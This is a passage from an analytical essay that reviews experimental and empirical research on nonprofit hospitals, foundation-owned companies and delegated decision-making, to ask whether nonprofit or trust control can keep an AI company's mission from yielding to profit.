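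| Who divided the money | Told of a duty to stakeholders | Average gift to charity, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | No | 962 |
| A manager the owner could not replace | No | 5,407 |
| A manager the owner could not replace | Yes | 3,925 |
| Managers competing to be hired | No | 2,126 |
| Managers competing to be hired | Yes | 1,654 |

Managers with secure jobs gave more than five times as much as owners. This supports the idea that people act differently when the profit is not theirs. But competition for the job cut managers' gifts by 61 per cent, even though the wage at stake was only about €1.13. Owners were less likely to rehire generous managers, and managers expected this, since their gifts were already lower in the first round.

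The competing managers still cared about the charity. In the last round, when they had no future job to lose, half of the hired managers gave everything to the charity. The instructions said that managers were not bound by the owner's wishes, but more than half of the competing managers felt bound by them, compared with about one in ten managers with secure jobs.

A mission guardian with no financial stake resembles the managers whom the owner could not replace. The experiment suggests that such a guardian also needs protection from dismissal by investors. It is less clear how much of the secure managers' generosity came from concern for the charity, because they earned far less than the owners stood to receive, and Fischer and colleagues had predicted that disliking this inequality would make them give more.

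The duty to stakeholders did not increase giving in either case. Among managers with secure jobs it may even have reduced it, although the difference could be due to chance. Fischer and colleagues suggest that managers may have read the code's list of stakeholders as a ranking, with shareholders first. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a similar duty, so the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on that duty alone. But the managers in the experiment only read one paragraph in a laboratory, while directors would have legal advice and years in an organisation with a mission.

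A more recent experiment casts doubt on whether job security is enough. Szymczak (2026), in *Delegated Social Responsibility*, gave agents flat wages and unenforceable contracts, then let them choose how hard to work and whether to move money to or from a third party. On average the agents took money from the third party, and those with more generous dispositions did not give more. They responded instead to the terms their employer had set.

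In the German experiment, managers with secure jobs gave away their owners' money, while Szymczak's agents were loyal to the people who paid them. This may be because Szymczak's principals set the wages and targets, whereas the experimenters paid the German managers. If so, a guardian might favor whoever sets its pay, even if it owns no shares and doesn't fear dismissal.

### A board that acts through a chief executive

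Delegation can also let people be selfish without making the selfish choice themselves. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which people repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. According to Fischer and colleagues, who adapted the design, competing agents at first gave as much as people who decided for themselves, but soon gave only half as much. Nobody had to order agents to be selfish, because agents knew they could lose the job by being generous.

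Avoiding blame is another reason to delegate. In *Shifting the Blame*, participants could delegate the choice between a fair and an unfair division of money, and others could punish them for the outcome. Delegating shifted much of the responsibility to someone else, which was a powerful motive to delegate.

But delegation does not always make outcomes more selfish. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), people chose whether to use an agent. Those who kept the decision for themselves gave less than agents did, perhaps because the most selfish people did not need an agent as an excuse.

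Whether this works against a mission guardian who acts through a chief executive depends on what the guardian wants. The principals in Hamman and colleagues' experiments kept whatever the recipient did not get, so they had a reason to hire selfish agents. A guardian who gains nothing from the company has no such reason, and a chief executive who wanted to please that guardian would favor the mission. But this requires the executive's job to depend on the guardian in practice. An executive who also needs investors' money and employees' loyalty has to please several groups, while the agents in the experiments had to please only the principals.

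Blame-shifting is harder to dismiss because it could affect even trustees with no interest in money. A small board is supposed to protect a mission because each member feels responsible for the result. If the members let the chief executive decide on a release, they may feel that the decision wasn't theirs. They can less easily use this excuse if the board itself must vote on dangerous releases.

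### Whether investors pay for impact

Investors who accept a lower return for the sake of a mission would make that mission easier to keep. In *Do Investors Care About Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) tested how much 527 experienced private investors and 125 wealthy people who specialised in investing for social impact would pay for sustainable investments. Some could choose an investment that saved half a ton of carbon dioxide, and others one that saved five tons. Both the private investors and the specialists would pay a substantial amount for sustainability, but not significantly more for ten times the impact.

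Investors who compared several sustainable options did respond to impact, but only to how much good each option did relative to the others. They felt good about choosing a sustainable investment whatever its impact, and Heeb and colleagues conclude that what investors will pay depends more on emotion than on calculation.

In the worked example, safety effort held steady as the company grew only if the value placed on safety grew in step with profit. People whose concern barely rises when a danger becomes ten times greater could care sincerely about safety and still let safety effort fall as profit grows.

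Jean-François Bonnefon, Augustin Landier, Parinitha Sastry and David Thesmar found that investors can be more sensitive to scale. They auctioned shares in companies that gave money to charity or took it away, and bids rose in proportion to the amount given. Bidders in the auction could compare companies, which may explain part of the difference from Heeb and colleagues' main result. But bidders did not offer more when the donation would happen only if they bought the share. They seemed to want to own part of a good company, whether or not their purchase did any good. Investors like these might pay extra for shares in an AI company with an admirable mission without asking whether the mission changes its decisions.

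### Whether a mission motivates staff

Employees may also give something up for a mission. In *Prosocial Managers, Employee Motivation, and the Creation of Shareholder Value*, Kajackaite and Sliwka (2018) set up small companies, each with an owner, a manager and an employee. The employee decided how much effort to put into producing resources, knowing that the manager would then choose what share to spend on a social cause. The experiments showed that managers who support social causes can increase employees' motivation. This helps a company fund its mission, but it also gives an owner who cares only about money a reason to hire such a manager. A company with devoted staff and a generous chief executive may therefore still have incentives that track profit.

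The effect seems to depend on who takes the job. In a 2014 experiment, Sebastian Fehrler and Michael Kosfeld let workers choose the mission their work would support, and found that this did not make them work harder on average. In a second experiment, about a third of participants chose a job with their preferred mission even when it cost them money, and these people worked substantially harder. A small AI laboratory might be able to hire mostly people like these. A company with thousands of employees would find this harder, especially if it also uses valuable shares to attract people.

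### From 20 francs to a fortune

The sums of money in these laboratory experiments were small. Fischer and colleagues' participants earned €10.95 on average for a session of one to two hours, and no one in Zurich could gain more than 20 francs by giving up the donation. Raising the offer from 10 to 20 francs changed the choice of a fifth of the Zurich students who decided alone for a single round. The results cannot show how many of the others would refuse shares worth millions of dollars. The harm was also small, so a person who took 20 francs might still refuse a fortune if accepting it put thousands of lives at risk.

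Participants also knew for certain that if they took the money, the donation would not happen. People at an AI company have to judge a danger that experts dispute, and someone who would profit from a release has a motive to believe the optimists. Over several years, they could come to see profitable decisions as safe and never feel that they had betrayed the mission. An experiment that lasts two hours and states the harm in advance leaves out this self-deception, so it may make people look more resistant to money than they would be at work.

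Random assignment lets researchers separate the effect of a role from the character of the person in it, but it also limits how well the results apply to companies, which choose their trustees and executives. Careful selection could fill these roles with people who are much firmer than the average student, while selection by investors or the chief executive could fill them with people who are less firm.

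The delegation experiments also let people who wanted the money for themselves hire the managers. A simple change to Fischer and colleagues' design would bring it closer to Anthropic's trust. Someone with a fixed wage and no share of the 10,000 would choose among the competing managers, and the owner would only receive the proceeds. The researchers could then multiply the sum by ten while keeping the charity's benefit the same, to see whether the managers' choices changed with the owner's profit.

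## Nonprofit hospitals, nursing homes and insurers compared with for-profit rivals

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in the United States treat the same illnesses, often in the same city, so researchers can compare how they behave with large sums at stake. About four in five hospitals are nonprofit, counting those run by governments, according to *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024). Like AI companies, nonprofit hospitals have to sell a service to survive. *Control Without Ownership*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, reports that donations supply only about 1 per cent of these hospitals' revenue (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025).

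Hospitals lose money on some patients and services. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays less on average than treatment costs. Emergency rooms attract patients who cannot pay, while heart surgery tends to be profitable. A nonprofit hospital gives up profit when it keeps an unprofitable service that a for-profit rival would close. It may still close the service if the losses grow or it needs the money for something else.

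### Services that lose money

In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter*, Horwitz sorted more than 30 medical services by profitability and compared which urban hospitals offered them between 1988 and 2000. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services, and government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones. Nonprofits often fell in between. Horwitz found that differences in the hospitals' objectives explained this pattern better than differences in what they pay for capital.

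Horwitz and Austin Nichols later repeated the comparison with surveys from 2014 to 2019 (Healthcare Economist, 2022). Government hospitals still offered the most unprofitable services, followed by nonprofits and then for-profits, according to Medical Economics. For-profit hospitals were much more likely than the others to offer heart surgery for adults.

Lewellen and colleagues compared 3,209 nonprofit and 1,082 for-profit hospitals between 2001 and 2018. Their quality index combines death rates, readmissions and patient satisfaction, using data from 2008 onwards.

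| Measure | Nonprofit hospitals | For-profit hospitals | Change when a nonprofit becomes for-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid patients, as a share of admissions | 18.9% | 16.5% | Down 1.3 percentage points |
| Free or discounted care, as a share of operating expenses | 1.7% | 1.8% | No clear change |
| Quality index (an average hospital scores about 0) | 0.08 | −0.29 | Down 0.13 |

Nonprofit hospitals treat somewhat more Medicaid patients than for-profit hospitals and score higher on quality, but they spend no more of their budgets on free care. The last column shows how the same hospitals changed over time. Quality fell by 0.13 at hospitals that became for-profit, about a third of the 0.37 gap between the two types. Much of the gap may therefore reflect where the hospitals are and whom they treat. The fall in Medicaid patients is only borderline statistically significant.

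Other comparisons of quality found smaller differences. *Hospital ownership and cost and quality of care* (2001) tracked Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, after the onset of four common conditions. Survival and later health did not differ by type of hospital, although Medicare paid more for patients who had gone to for-profit hospitals. *Hospital Ownership and Financial Performance* (Shen, Eggleston and colleagues, 2005) reviewed research since 1990 and found that studies with weaker methods tended to find larger financial differences between nonprofits and for-profits.

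### Hospitals that changed owner

Hospital ownership is not randomly assigned. A nonprofit hospital usually converts to for-profit ownership as a last resort, after years of weak finances have left it unable to pay for needed investment. If its care then gets worse, or improves, the cause may be the earlier decline or the new owner's cash, respectively, rather than the change in ownership.

A study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* examined 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2007. They were struggling financially before they converted, according to AJMC's *Financial, Clinical Outcomes for Hospitals Converting to For-Profit Status*. Ashish Jha, the study's senior author, concluded that ownership status is "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care. *Changes in Hospital Performance after Ownership Conversions*, which covers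 1987 to 1998, found that hospitals that became for-profit raised their profit margins and cut staff more deeply than any other converted hospitals, but did not reduce unprofitable care.

Herpfer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of hospitals' earlier decline. Many states require an attorney general or health agency to approve a conversion, and states have changed their rules at different times. Hospitals convert less often where the rules are stricter, and the researchers used this to isolate conversions that depended on the law rather than on a hospital's own troubles. Of the 5,064 hospitals in their sample, 509 became for-profit between 1991 and 2019.

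Hospitals that converted from nonprofit to for-profit spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer Medicaid patients and cut back on social workers. They kept fewer intensive-care beds for trauma and psychiatric patients and more for surgical patients, who are more profitable. Patient satisfaction fell. Emergency rooms at nearby nonprofits received more patients, so the conversions also burdened hospitals that had not converted.

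This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but only if states changed their laws for reasons unrelated to how their hospitals were faring. Lewellen and colleagues warn that states passed many of these laws in the late 1990s, reportedly in response to recent takeovers. Herpfer and colleagues answer that the changes did not follow waves of conversions and that states partly copied their neighbours. Even if they are right, the result applies to hospitals that a legal hurdle could stop from converting, which may differ from hospitals so desperate that they would have converted anyway.

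Herpfer and colleagues also found that conversion did not make the hospitals more profitable overall, because they paid more tax and received less public support. Many of the services they cut were ones that nonprofit hospitals must provide to keep their federal tax exemption. Herpfer and colleagues conclude that nonprofit hospitals provide roughly as much community benefit as the public pays for through tax breaks and other support. If so, a hospital might run an emergency room at a loss partly because closing it would cost more in tax. The hospital would then be responding partly to a financial incentive, though one that supports its mission.

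### Nursing homes

Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) reports that more than two-thirds of American nursing homes are for-profit, and that ample research has found lower quality in these homes than in nonprofit ones. As with hospitals, the comparison is difficult because the two kinds of home may attract different residents.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known recent study of what happens when an owner's profit motive becomes stronger. It used records of individual Medicare patients to measure the effect of private equity ownership of nursing homes. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and usually aim to sell them at a gain within several years. Their share of nursing homes rose from less than 1 per cent in 2005 to 9 per cent in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients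 Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

Nursing homes owned by private equity firms took in healthier patients, which would make the homes look safer than they were. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using differences in which home patients entered that were unrelated to their health. They found that private equity ownership raised deaths by 11 per cent, and that the homes also had fewer nurses and complied less with care standards. In an earlier version of the paper, they described the effects as "nuanced", with the harm falling on a subset of patients.

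Herpfer and colleagues point out that research of this kind mostly compares for-profit owners with each other. It therefore cannot show what nonprofit control would have achieved, but it does show that legal form is too crude a measure of incentives, because two for-profit owners can differ enough to affect how many patients die. An AI company's legal form may likewise matter less than how much its managers and investors stand to gain.

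### Responses to higher payments

The most direct test of how nonprofits respond to money comes from California, where the government began to pay hospitals extra for treating poor patients. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) used the change to separate two explanations of why nonprofits might behave differently from for-profits. Nonprofit managers might chase profit less because they can't keep it, or they might be more altruistic.

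Duggan's findings fitted neither explanation. Private nonprofit hospitals were "just as responsive to financial incentives" as for-profit ones and no more altruistic. The main difference was between private hospitals, whether nonprofit or for-profit, and public ones. A strong response to incentives does not by itself prove greed, because a charitable hospital would also want to treat more poor patients once someone helped to pay for them. But the programme cost several billion dollars, and Duggan found no improvement in the health of the poor.

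Horwitz found that for-profit hospitals adjusted their services more than nonprofit or government hospitals did when the profitability of a service changed. Herpfer and colleagues found that for-profit hospitals increased spending on buildings and equipment more than nonprofits did when returns in the health care sector were high. Nonprofits increased this spending more when the number of uninsured people in the area grew.

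The three results could all be right. Duggan studied a new payment for patients many hospitals could already treat. Opening a heart unit or constructing a building, by contrast, takes years and needs board approval. Nonprofit control may slow large decisions while having little effect on which patients a hospital pursues day to day. If the same holds for AI, a mission guardian would have more influence over whether to build or release a model than over how hard the sales staff push it.

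Healthcare Dive reports that in Horwitz and Nichols's data, nonprofit and government hospitals favored profitable services more where for-profit hospitals had a larger share of the market. This could be because for-profits take the lucrative patients and leave other hospitals short of money, or because for-profits settle where lucrative services are in demand. In either case, the gap between nonprofits and for-profits is likely to be smallest in markets full of profit-seeking rivals, which is where a mission-minded AI company would operate.

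### Responses to losses

The 2008 stock market crash made many nonprofit hospitals poorer because they had invested in shares. It did not directly change what a hospital could earn from a given patient or service, so a hospital that already maximised profit and could still borrow would have had little reason to change its prices or services.

Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017), in *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks*, found that the average nonprofit hospital did not raise its prices after losing wealth, but that those with substantial market power did. Hospitals also dropped unprofitable services and kept profitable ones. Healthcare Economist's *Do Hospitals Cost Shift* (2013), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, lists trauma centres and treatment for alcohol and drug addiction among the unprofitable services. Hospitals spent less on advanced medical records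 but did not cut staff.

Dranove and colleagues call this mixed evidence on whether nonprofits behave differently from for-profits. It favours the nonprofits on how they behaved before their losses. A hospital that can raise its prices after a loss was probably charging less than it could have before, and a hospital that closes a trauma centre when it becomes poorer was presumably willing to pay for one when it was richer. But the same facts show that this generosity depended on having money to spare, since the hospitals cut back even though doing so had not become more profitable.

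*Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that nonprofit hospitals nevertheless protect patients better than for-profits do when money is short. The study used confidential patient records to see what happened when hospitals became less able to borrow. Deaths rose more in for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones, which had no significant increase, and differences between the patients did not explain the gap. The harm in for-profit hospitals was concentrated among patients with public insurance or high-risk diagnoses.

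Part of this may reflect finances rather than motives, because the same credit squeeze hit for-profit hospitals harder. That matters for the claim about AI, because a mission-minded company that depended on outside finance could be as exposed to one as a for-profit hospital.

*Investment Decisions of Nonprofit Firms* found that nonprofit hospitals use spare cash much as shareholder-owned companies do. For each dollar a hospital received from its financial assets, its capital spending rose by 10 to 28 cents. Executive pay, other salaries and perks did not rise significantly. This counts against the theory that a nonprofit's staff take its surplus for themselves, at least when the surplus comes from investments.

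### Market power and prices

A company with few competitors can raise its prices without losing many customers, so it gives up more profit by keeping prices low. Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurance plans provide a test. They were traditionally nonprofit, but some had become for-profit companies by the time Hall and Conover studied them in *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions* (2003). The plans were then the largest health insurers in almost every state.

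*Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit* (Dafny, 2019) examined insurers' conversions to for-profit status in 11 states, covering 28 local markets. An earlier version used data on employers' health plans from 1997 to 2009, according to The Incidental Economist's *For vs not for profit insurers*. That version, which Dafny wrote with Subramaniam Ramanarayanan, found no significant effect on average premiums. But in markets where the converting insurer had a large share, both it and its rivals raised premiums. Medicaid enrollment also rose in those markets, which suggests that some families had given up private insurance.

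These results are some of the best evidence that nonprofit control weakens the response to profit. The insurers whose prices rose after conversion were the ones that could gain most from higher prices, so they had apparently held back the most as nonprofits. This is the opposite of the worked example, in which a company with a fixed mission gives up less as more profit becomes available. It also counts against Philipson and Posner's argument that altruistic firms exploit market power as others do.

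Another possible explanation is that a nonprofit insurer nobody monitored failed to raise its prices out of inertia. Customers would still have benefited, but an AI company could not count on inertia to make it careful. Converting to for-profit status also brings new managers and investors, so Dafny's results don't show which change raised the premiums.

The hospitals that raised prices after 2008 show that a nonprofit can stop holding prices down without converting to for-profit status. A nonprofit with unused market power can raise prices when it needs money.

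American courts have sometimes treated nonprofit status as a reason to worry less about hospital mergers, on the theory that a nonprofit would use the profits from weaker competition to care for the poor. Capps, Carlton and David (2017), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, tested this with California data from 2001 to 2011, using three measures of charity care, two in dollars and one based on the amount of service. When competition fell, nonprofit hospitals were no more likely than for-profit ones to provide more charity care or unprofitable services. The version published in 2020 reached the same conclusion.

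Their study does not test whether nonprofits raise prices when they can, so it is compatible with Dafny's. But it weakens the argument for letting a mission-minded company become dominant on the grounds that it will spend the proceeds well.

### How boards pay and dismiss chief executives

In *Managerial Incentives in Nonprofit Organizations*, Brickley and Van Horn (2002) found that chief executives' pay and dismissals at a large sample of nonprofit hospitals followed return on assets, a measure of profit relative to what a hospital owns. They found no sign that boards gave chief executives explicit incentives for altruistic work. The link between poor returns and a change of chief executive appeared stronger than in for-profit companies.

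Lewellen and colleagues reach similar conclusions about nonprofits using data on 2,003 hospitals from 2000 to 2018. Moving from the least profitable fifth of hospitals to the most profitable raised the chief executive's pay by about 13 per cent. About 10.8 per cent of chief executives in the most profitable fifth left each year, compared with 15.4 per cent in the least profitable. Neither the amount of charity care nor death rates had a clear effect on pay or departures, but chief executives were more likely to leave when patients were dissatisfied.

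Unlike Brickley and Van Horn, they conclude that money matters less to the careers of nonprofit chief executives than to those of their for-profit counterparts. They compare pay in a small sample of 14 listed hospital companies and 21 large nonprofit systems. Nonprofit chief executives have no shares, while the median chief executive of a listed company held shares and options worth $27.2 million and would gain about $218,000 from a 1 per cent rise in the share price.

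Boards may rely on profit partly because it is easier to measure than charity or quality. They also seem to punish losses more than they reward high profits. This suggests that they care more about reaching a minimum profit than about making as much money as possible, like the investors in the worked example who demanded at least 90*k*.

Outside pressure can move a nonprofit's incentives closer to those of a business, even when its legal form stays the same. *Does Managed Care Change the Management of Nonprofit Hospitals* followed about 1,500 nonprofit hospitals from 1992 to 1996, as health maintenance organisations (insurers that control which care they will pay for) spread across the country. At first, executives' pay was only very weakly linked to profit. As these insurers spread, hospitals paid their top executives more for raising profits, and executive turnover rose, mainly at the less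 profitable hospitals.

*What Do Nonprofit Hospitals Reward*, however, used data from after the 2010 health reform and found mixed evidence that pay followed financial results and a significant link between pay and patient satisfaction. Because patient satisfaction is a standard survey measure, this link suggests that boards can reward progress on a mission if someone measures it for them. No comparable survey exists for the risk an AI model poses to the public.

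### An industry that needs far more capital

Hospitals are a mature, slow-growing, local business. The profit at stake in an AI company may multiply within a few years, and no hospital study covers a change of that size. Nonprofit hospitals that converted to for-profit status were usually in financial trouble, whereas an AI company may face the strongest pressure to change its structure when it is doing well and investors are eager to fund its growth.

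A nonprofit hospital that can't finance new buildings may have to accept a for-profit owner, and a nonprofit that builds large AI models may similarly have to give investors what they ask for. Hospitals can fund much of their investment from patients' bills and savings, but an AI company that spends far more than it earns can't. Evidence from hospitals under financial strain is therefore more relevant to such a company than evidence from financially secure ones.

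Staff incentives also differ between nonprofit hospitals and AI companies. Nobody at a nonprofit hospital owns shares in it, and its independent directors typically serve without pay. AI companies under nonprofit or trust control have given their employees valuable shares. The hospital evidence therefore probably overstates how far nonprofit or trust control would free an AI company from profit incentives.

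Hospitals also differ from AI companies in that their mission often requires them to provide more care, which usually brings in some revenue even if it does not cover the cost. An AI company's mission may require it to withhold a finished model, which brings in no revenue and helps competitors. The closest hospital equivalent would be refusing to perform a lucrative operation because it would do more harm than good, and none of these studies measures how often nonprofits do that.

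Nonprofit hospitals also answer to outside authorities that know roughly what hospitals are supposed to provide. Tax rules require community benefits, and state attorneys general can block a sale or remove directors. Nonprofit hospitals are taken over less often than for-profit ones, and Lewellen and colleagues attribute more than half of that gap to government oversight. Attorneys general can also oversee a nonprofit that controls an AI company, but they have few staff for the work. In more than half of the states, fewer than four staff members oversaw all of the state's nonprofits, according to a 2004 count that Lewellen and colleagues cite.

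## Companies owned by foundations

Unlike most nonprofit hospitals, which treat patients themselves, an enterprise foundation controls a separate business with its own board, managers and often outside investors. OpenAI's foundation has a similar structure. Some enterprise foundations have controlled large companies for more than a century, so they provide a long record of what happens when the people who control a company cannot keep its profits.

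*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) describes the usual arrangement. An entrepreneur gives shares in the company to a foundation and can never take them back. The foundation has no owners, and its board normally chooses its own successors and must follow the purposes the founder wrote into the charter. At a minimum, the board appoints the company's directors and approves major decisions about acquisitions and capital. Most foundations also want a say in strategy and the choice of chief executive. A Danish government authority checks that foundations obey the law and their charters, but it cannot overrule their business decisions.

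Foundation ownership takes different forms. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through a holding company with about 28 per cent of the shares and 77 per cent of the votes. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns almost all the equity but has no votes, an arrangement similar to Patagonia's.

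Many charters make the success of the business a purpose in its own right. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) quotes the charter of the Hempel Foundation, which controls a Danish paint maker. The foundation's directors must secure the company "on a sound business and economic basis" before spending profits on charity. A director of such a foundation who ignored profit would be neglecting its mission. Most enterprise foundations are therefore closer to the income-generating model than to the socially oriented one.

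Foundations that control companies are rare in the United States because a 1969 law limits a private foundation to 20 per cent of a company's voting stock. Congress feared that foundation managers would become absorbed in making the business succeed and neglect their charitable work. This is the opposite of the usual hope for an AI company, which is that the nonprofit's purpose will shape the business.

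### Profits at listed companies

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) is the broadest comparison of foundation-owned companies with others. Schröder and Thomsen searched ownership databases, annual reports and company websites for listed companies in which a foundation was the largest owner and held at least 20 per cent of the votes. They left out banks, utilities and foundations with links to governments. They matched each company with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. The sample has 296 companies, 97 of them foundation-owned, and 4,466 yearly observations from 2001 to 2020.

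One of their measures is return on assets, or profit relative to what the company owns. Another is Tobin's *q*, which they calculate as the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by the value of its assets in the accounts. A *q* of 1.6 means investors value the business at 1.6 times the value of the assets in its accounts. A high *q* can reflect good management, but also patents, brands or expected growth that the accounts leave out.

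Schröder and Thomsen also studied how a company's share price moved when it announced an acquisition. Economists often use acquisitions to detect weak oversight, because unsupervised managers may overpay to run a larger company. For each deal, the researchers measured how far the buyer's shares beat or trailed an American stock index over periods of three to eleven days around the announcement.

On every measure, the foundation-owned companies did at least as well as the others.

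| Measure | Main estimates for foundation-owned companies | Another estimate from the same study |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets, before depreciation | 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher | 1.5 points higher at the median |
| Return on assets, after depreciation | 0.3 to 0.6 points higher | No clear difference where the foundation took over within the past 45 years |
| Tobin's *q* | 0.51 to 0.54 higher | 0.07 higher at the median |
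| Share-price gain around acquisitions | 4.5 to 4.9 points higher | 0.3 to 0.7 points higher in a simple comparison of averages |

The advantage looks clear in the second column but much smaller in the third. Profit before depreciation leaves out the cost of wearing out buildings and machines, so it makes companies that invest heavily look more profitable than they are, and Schröder and Thomsen find that foundation-owned companies do invest more. The average gap in *q* is seven times the gap at the median, so a few very highly valued companies probably account for much of the average. The acquisition estimates are based on only 196 deals.

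Another problem is that the two groups are concentrated in different countries. By Schröder and Thomsen's count, companies in the United States and Japan supply nearly half of the observations in the comparison group but less than 4 per cent of those for foundation-owned companies. About a quarter of the foundation-owned observations are Danish. The main estimates adjust for industry, economic growth and the type of legal system, but not for individual countries. Schröder and Thomsen report that matching by country as well gives consistent results.

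### Whether foundation ownership causes the difference

Founders rarely set up a foundation to preserve a failing business, so these companies may have been unusually good from the start. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations have held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could foresee success over so long a period. They also find that the companies with the oldest foundations do best, although an initial advantage should have faded most in those companies.

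But survivorship bias could produce the same pattern. The sample uses owners identified from 2020 data, so it may miss companies that failed before then. A weak company is more likely to fail within 60 years under a foundation than within ten, so the companies that have lasted 60 years would tend to be stronger.

One of several attempts to get around this problem relies on differences in how friendly countries' laws are to enterprise foundations. It implies that foundation ownership raises return on assets by 12 to 19 percentage points, which is hard to believe when the average company in the sample earns about 11 per cent. Countries with friendly foundation laws probably differ in other ways that affect profit.

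The 2008 financial crisis provided a better test, because it hit companies suddenly while their owners stayed the same. Afterwards, *q* rose by 0.17 to 0.38 more at foundation-owned companies than at similar companies with other owners. This suggests that foundation ownership helped companies through the crisis, perhaps because foundation-owned companies borrow less.

The most direct test would follow companies that change owner, as researchers have done with hospitals. Thomsen's review describes a 2015 study in which he and a colleague compared Danish companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not, and found no significant effect on performance. Schröder and Thomsen conclude that foundation ownership is financially competitive where founders have chosen it, but not that it is better.

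Enterprise foundations paid for much of this research. Schröder and Thomsen thank nine foundations, including the Carlsberg, Lundbeck and Novo Nordisk foundations, and one other funder for financial support. *Enterprise Foundation Law in a Comparative Perspective*, by Sanders and Thomsen, lists Thomsen as Novo Nordisk Foundation Professor of Enterprise Foundation Governance. The funding doesn't prove bias, and Schröder and Thomsen report their weaker estimates along with the strong ones. But Thomsen is also an author of most of the Danish studies, so confirmation from researchers with other funding would be stronger evidence than another paper from the same group.

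### Weaker results in Germany

German researchers have found less favourable results. In *Foundation owned firms*, Draheim and Franke (2017) compared foundation-owned companies with matched family firms and found that the foundation-owned companies performed slightly worse financially. According to Thomsen's review, their earlier work found that return on assets was lower, though possibly by chance, and that return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' own money) was clearly lower. Part of the gap in return on equity may come from cautious financing, because a company that borrows less usually earns less on each euro of equity in good years.

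Block, Jarchow and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany*, compared 106 companies owned at least partly by charitable foundations with 30 owned at least partly by family foundations, which support the founder's relatives. Return on assets was about 3 percentage points lower under charitable foundations than under family foundations. Block and colleagues suggest that people who run charities may lack the business knowledge or the motivation to supervise managers.

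A charity might also earn less because it chose to give up profit for its purpose, but the study doesn't measure what any forgone profit went toward. Schröder and Thomsen's international data show the opposite pattern in profit margins, which were about 3 to 4 points higher under charitable foundations than under family ones, with no clear difference in return on assets. I therefore doubt that a charitable purpose consistently affects profit.

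Thomsen's review also reports that foundation-owned companies tend to grow more slowly. Sales at Danish ones rose by 4.8 per cent a year between 2000 and 2012, compared with 6.7 per cent at other companies. Foundations dislike issuing shares that would dilute their control and are reluctant to borrow for acquisitions. A brewery can survive slower growth, but a developer of large AI models that grew this cautiously could fall behind its rivals within a year or two.

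### Distance between the foundation and the company

The directors of an enterprise foundation have little personal reason to care about profit. Hansmann and Thomsen found that those in their Danish sample earned a fixed fee, averaging a little over $13,000 a year, and that some earned nothing. Their average age was 64, so few were looking for a better job. Outsiders could almost never remove them. The secure managers in the German experiment gave more than half of the owner's money to charity. The foundation directors had even less at stake, yet their companies were about as profitable as others in Denmark.

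To find out why, Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 foundation-owned companies, using data from 2003 to 2008. An earlier version of their paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), called the feature that interested them "managerial distance", meaning how separate a foundation's identity is from its company's. The distance is smallest when the same people sit on both boards and the foundation has no office of its own. It is greatest when the foundation has separate directors and premises and supervises several businesses.

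They scored each foundation from 0 to 5, with one point for each of these features:

- no more than two people sit on both boards
- the company has outside shareholders, but its shares do not trade on the stock market
- its shares trade on the stock market
- the foundation owns more than one company
- the foundation has a different address from the company
- the charter gives the foundation a general charitable purpose

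A company's shares cannot be both listed and unlisted, so the highest possible score is five.

Each extra point of distance between the foundation and the company was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 5 per cent. Each point was also associated with 1.6 times the odds of the company replacing its chief executive, and this link seemed stronger when profits were poor.

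Profit could be causing distance, since a successful company can more easily list its shares or pay for a separate office. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this by scoring 84 of the foundations as they stood in 1998. Those scores predicted later profits, but 1998 profits did not predict higher scores later, which is some evidence that distance comes first. The evidence is weaker because the scores hardly changed over time, so the researchers were mostly comparing different companies. When they looked only at changes within each company, the association was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

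Hansmann and Thomsen argue that distance from the company makes a foundation's directors "virtual owners", who view the company as a profit-seeking outside owner would. They expected a charitable purpose to strengthen this attitude because profits pay for grants, and wrote that such foundations in effect "have a profit motive". The effect of the charitable purpose alone was too weak to confirm this expectation.

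People who want a nonprofit to restrain an AI company often ask for the same features, especially separate directors who don't answer to the chief executive. In Denmark those features were associated with higher profit and faster dismissal of managers who failed to deliver it. Independence probably helps a board pursue whatever purpose it has. That purpose includes profit when a foundation is chartered to keep a paint company thriving, but a board with only a safety mission might use the same independence to resist profit.

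The opposite arrangement has also done badly in Denmark. A 1988 law let cooperative savings banks become companies controlled by foundations, and it required most of a foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too. Of the 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Several failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, partly because their foundations supervised them poorly. Parliament removed the requirement for overlapping boards in 2011. Nonprofit control did not make these banks prudent or bring them good profits, probably because the bankers were supervising themselves.

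### What equal profits leave open

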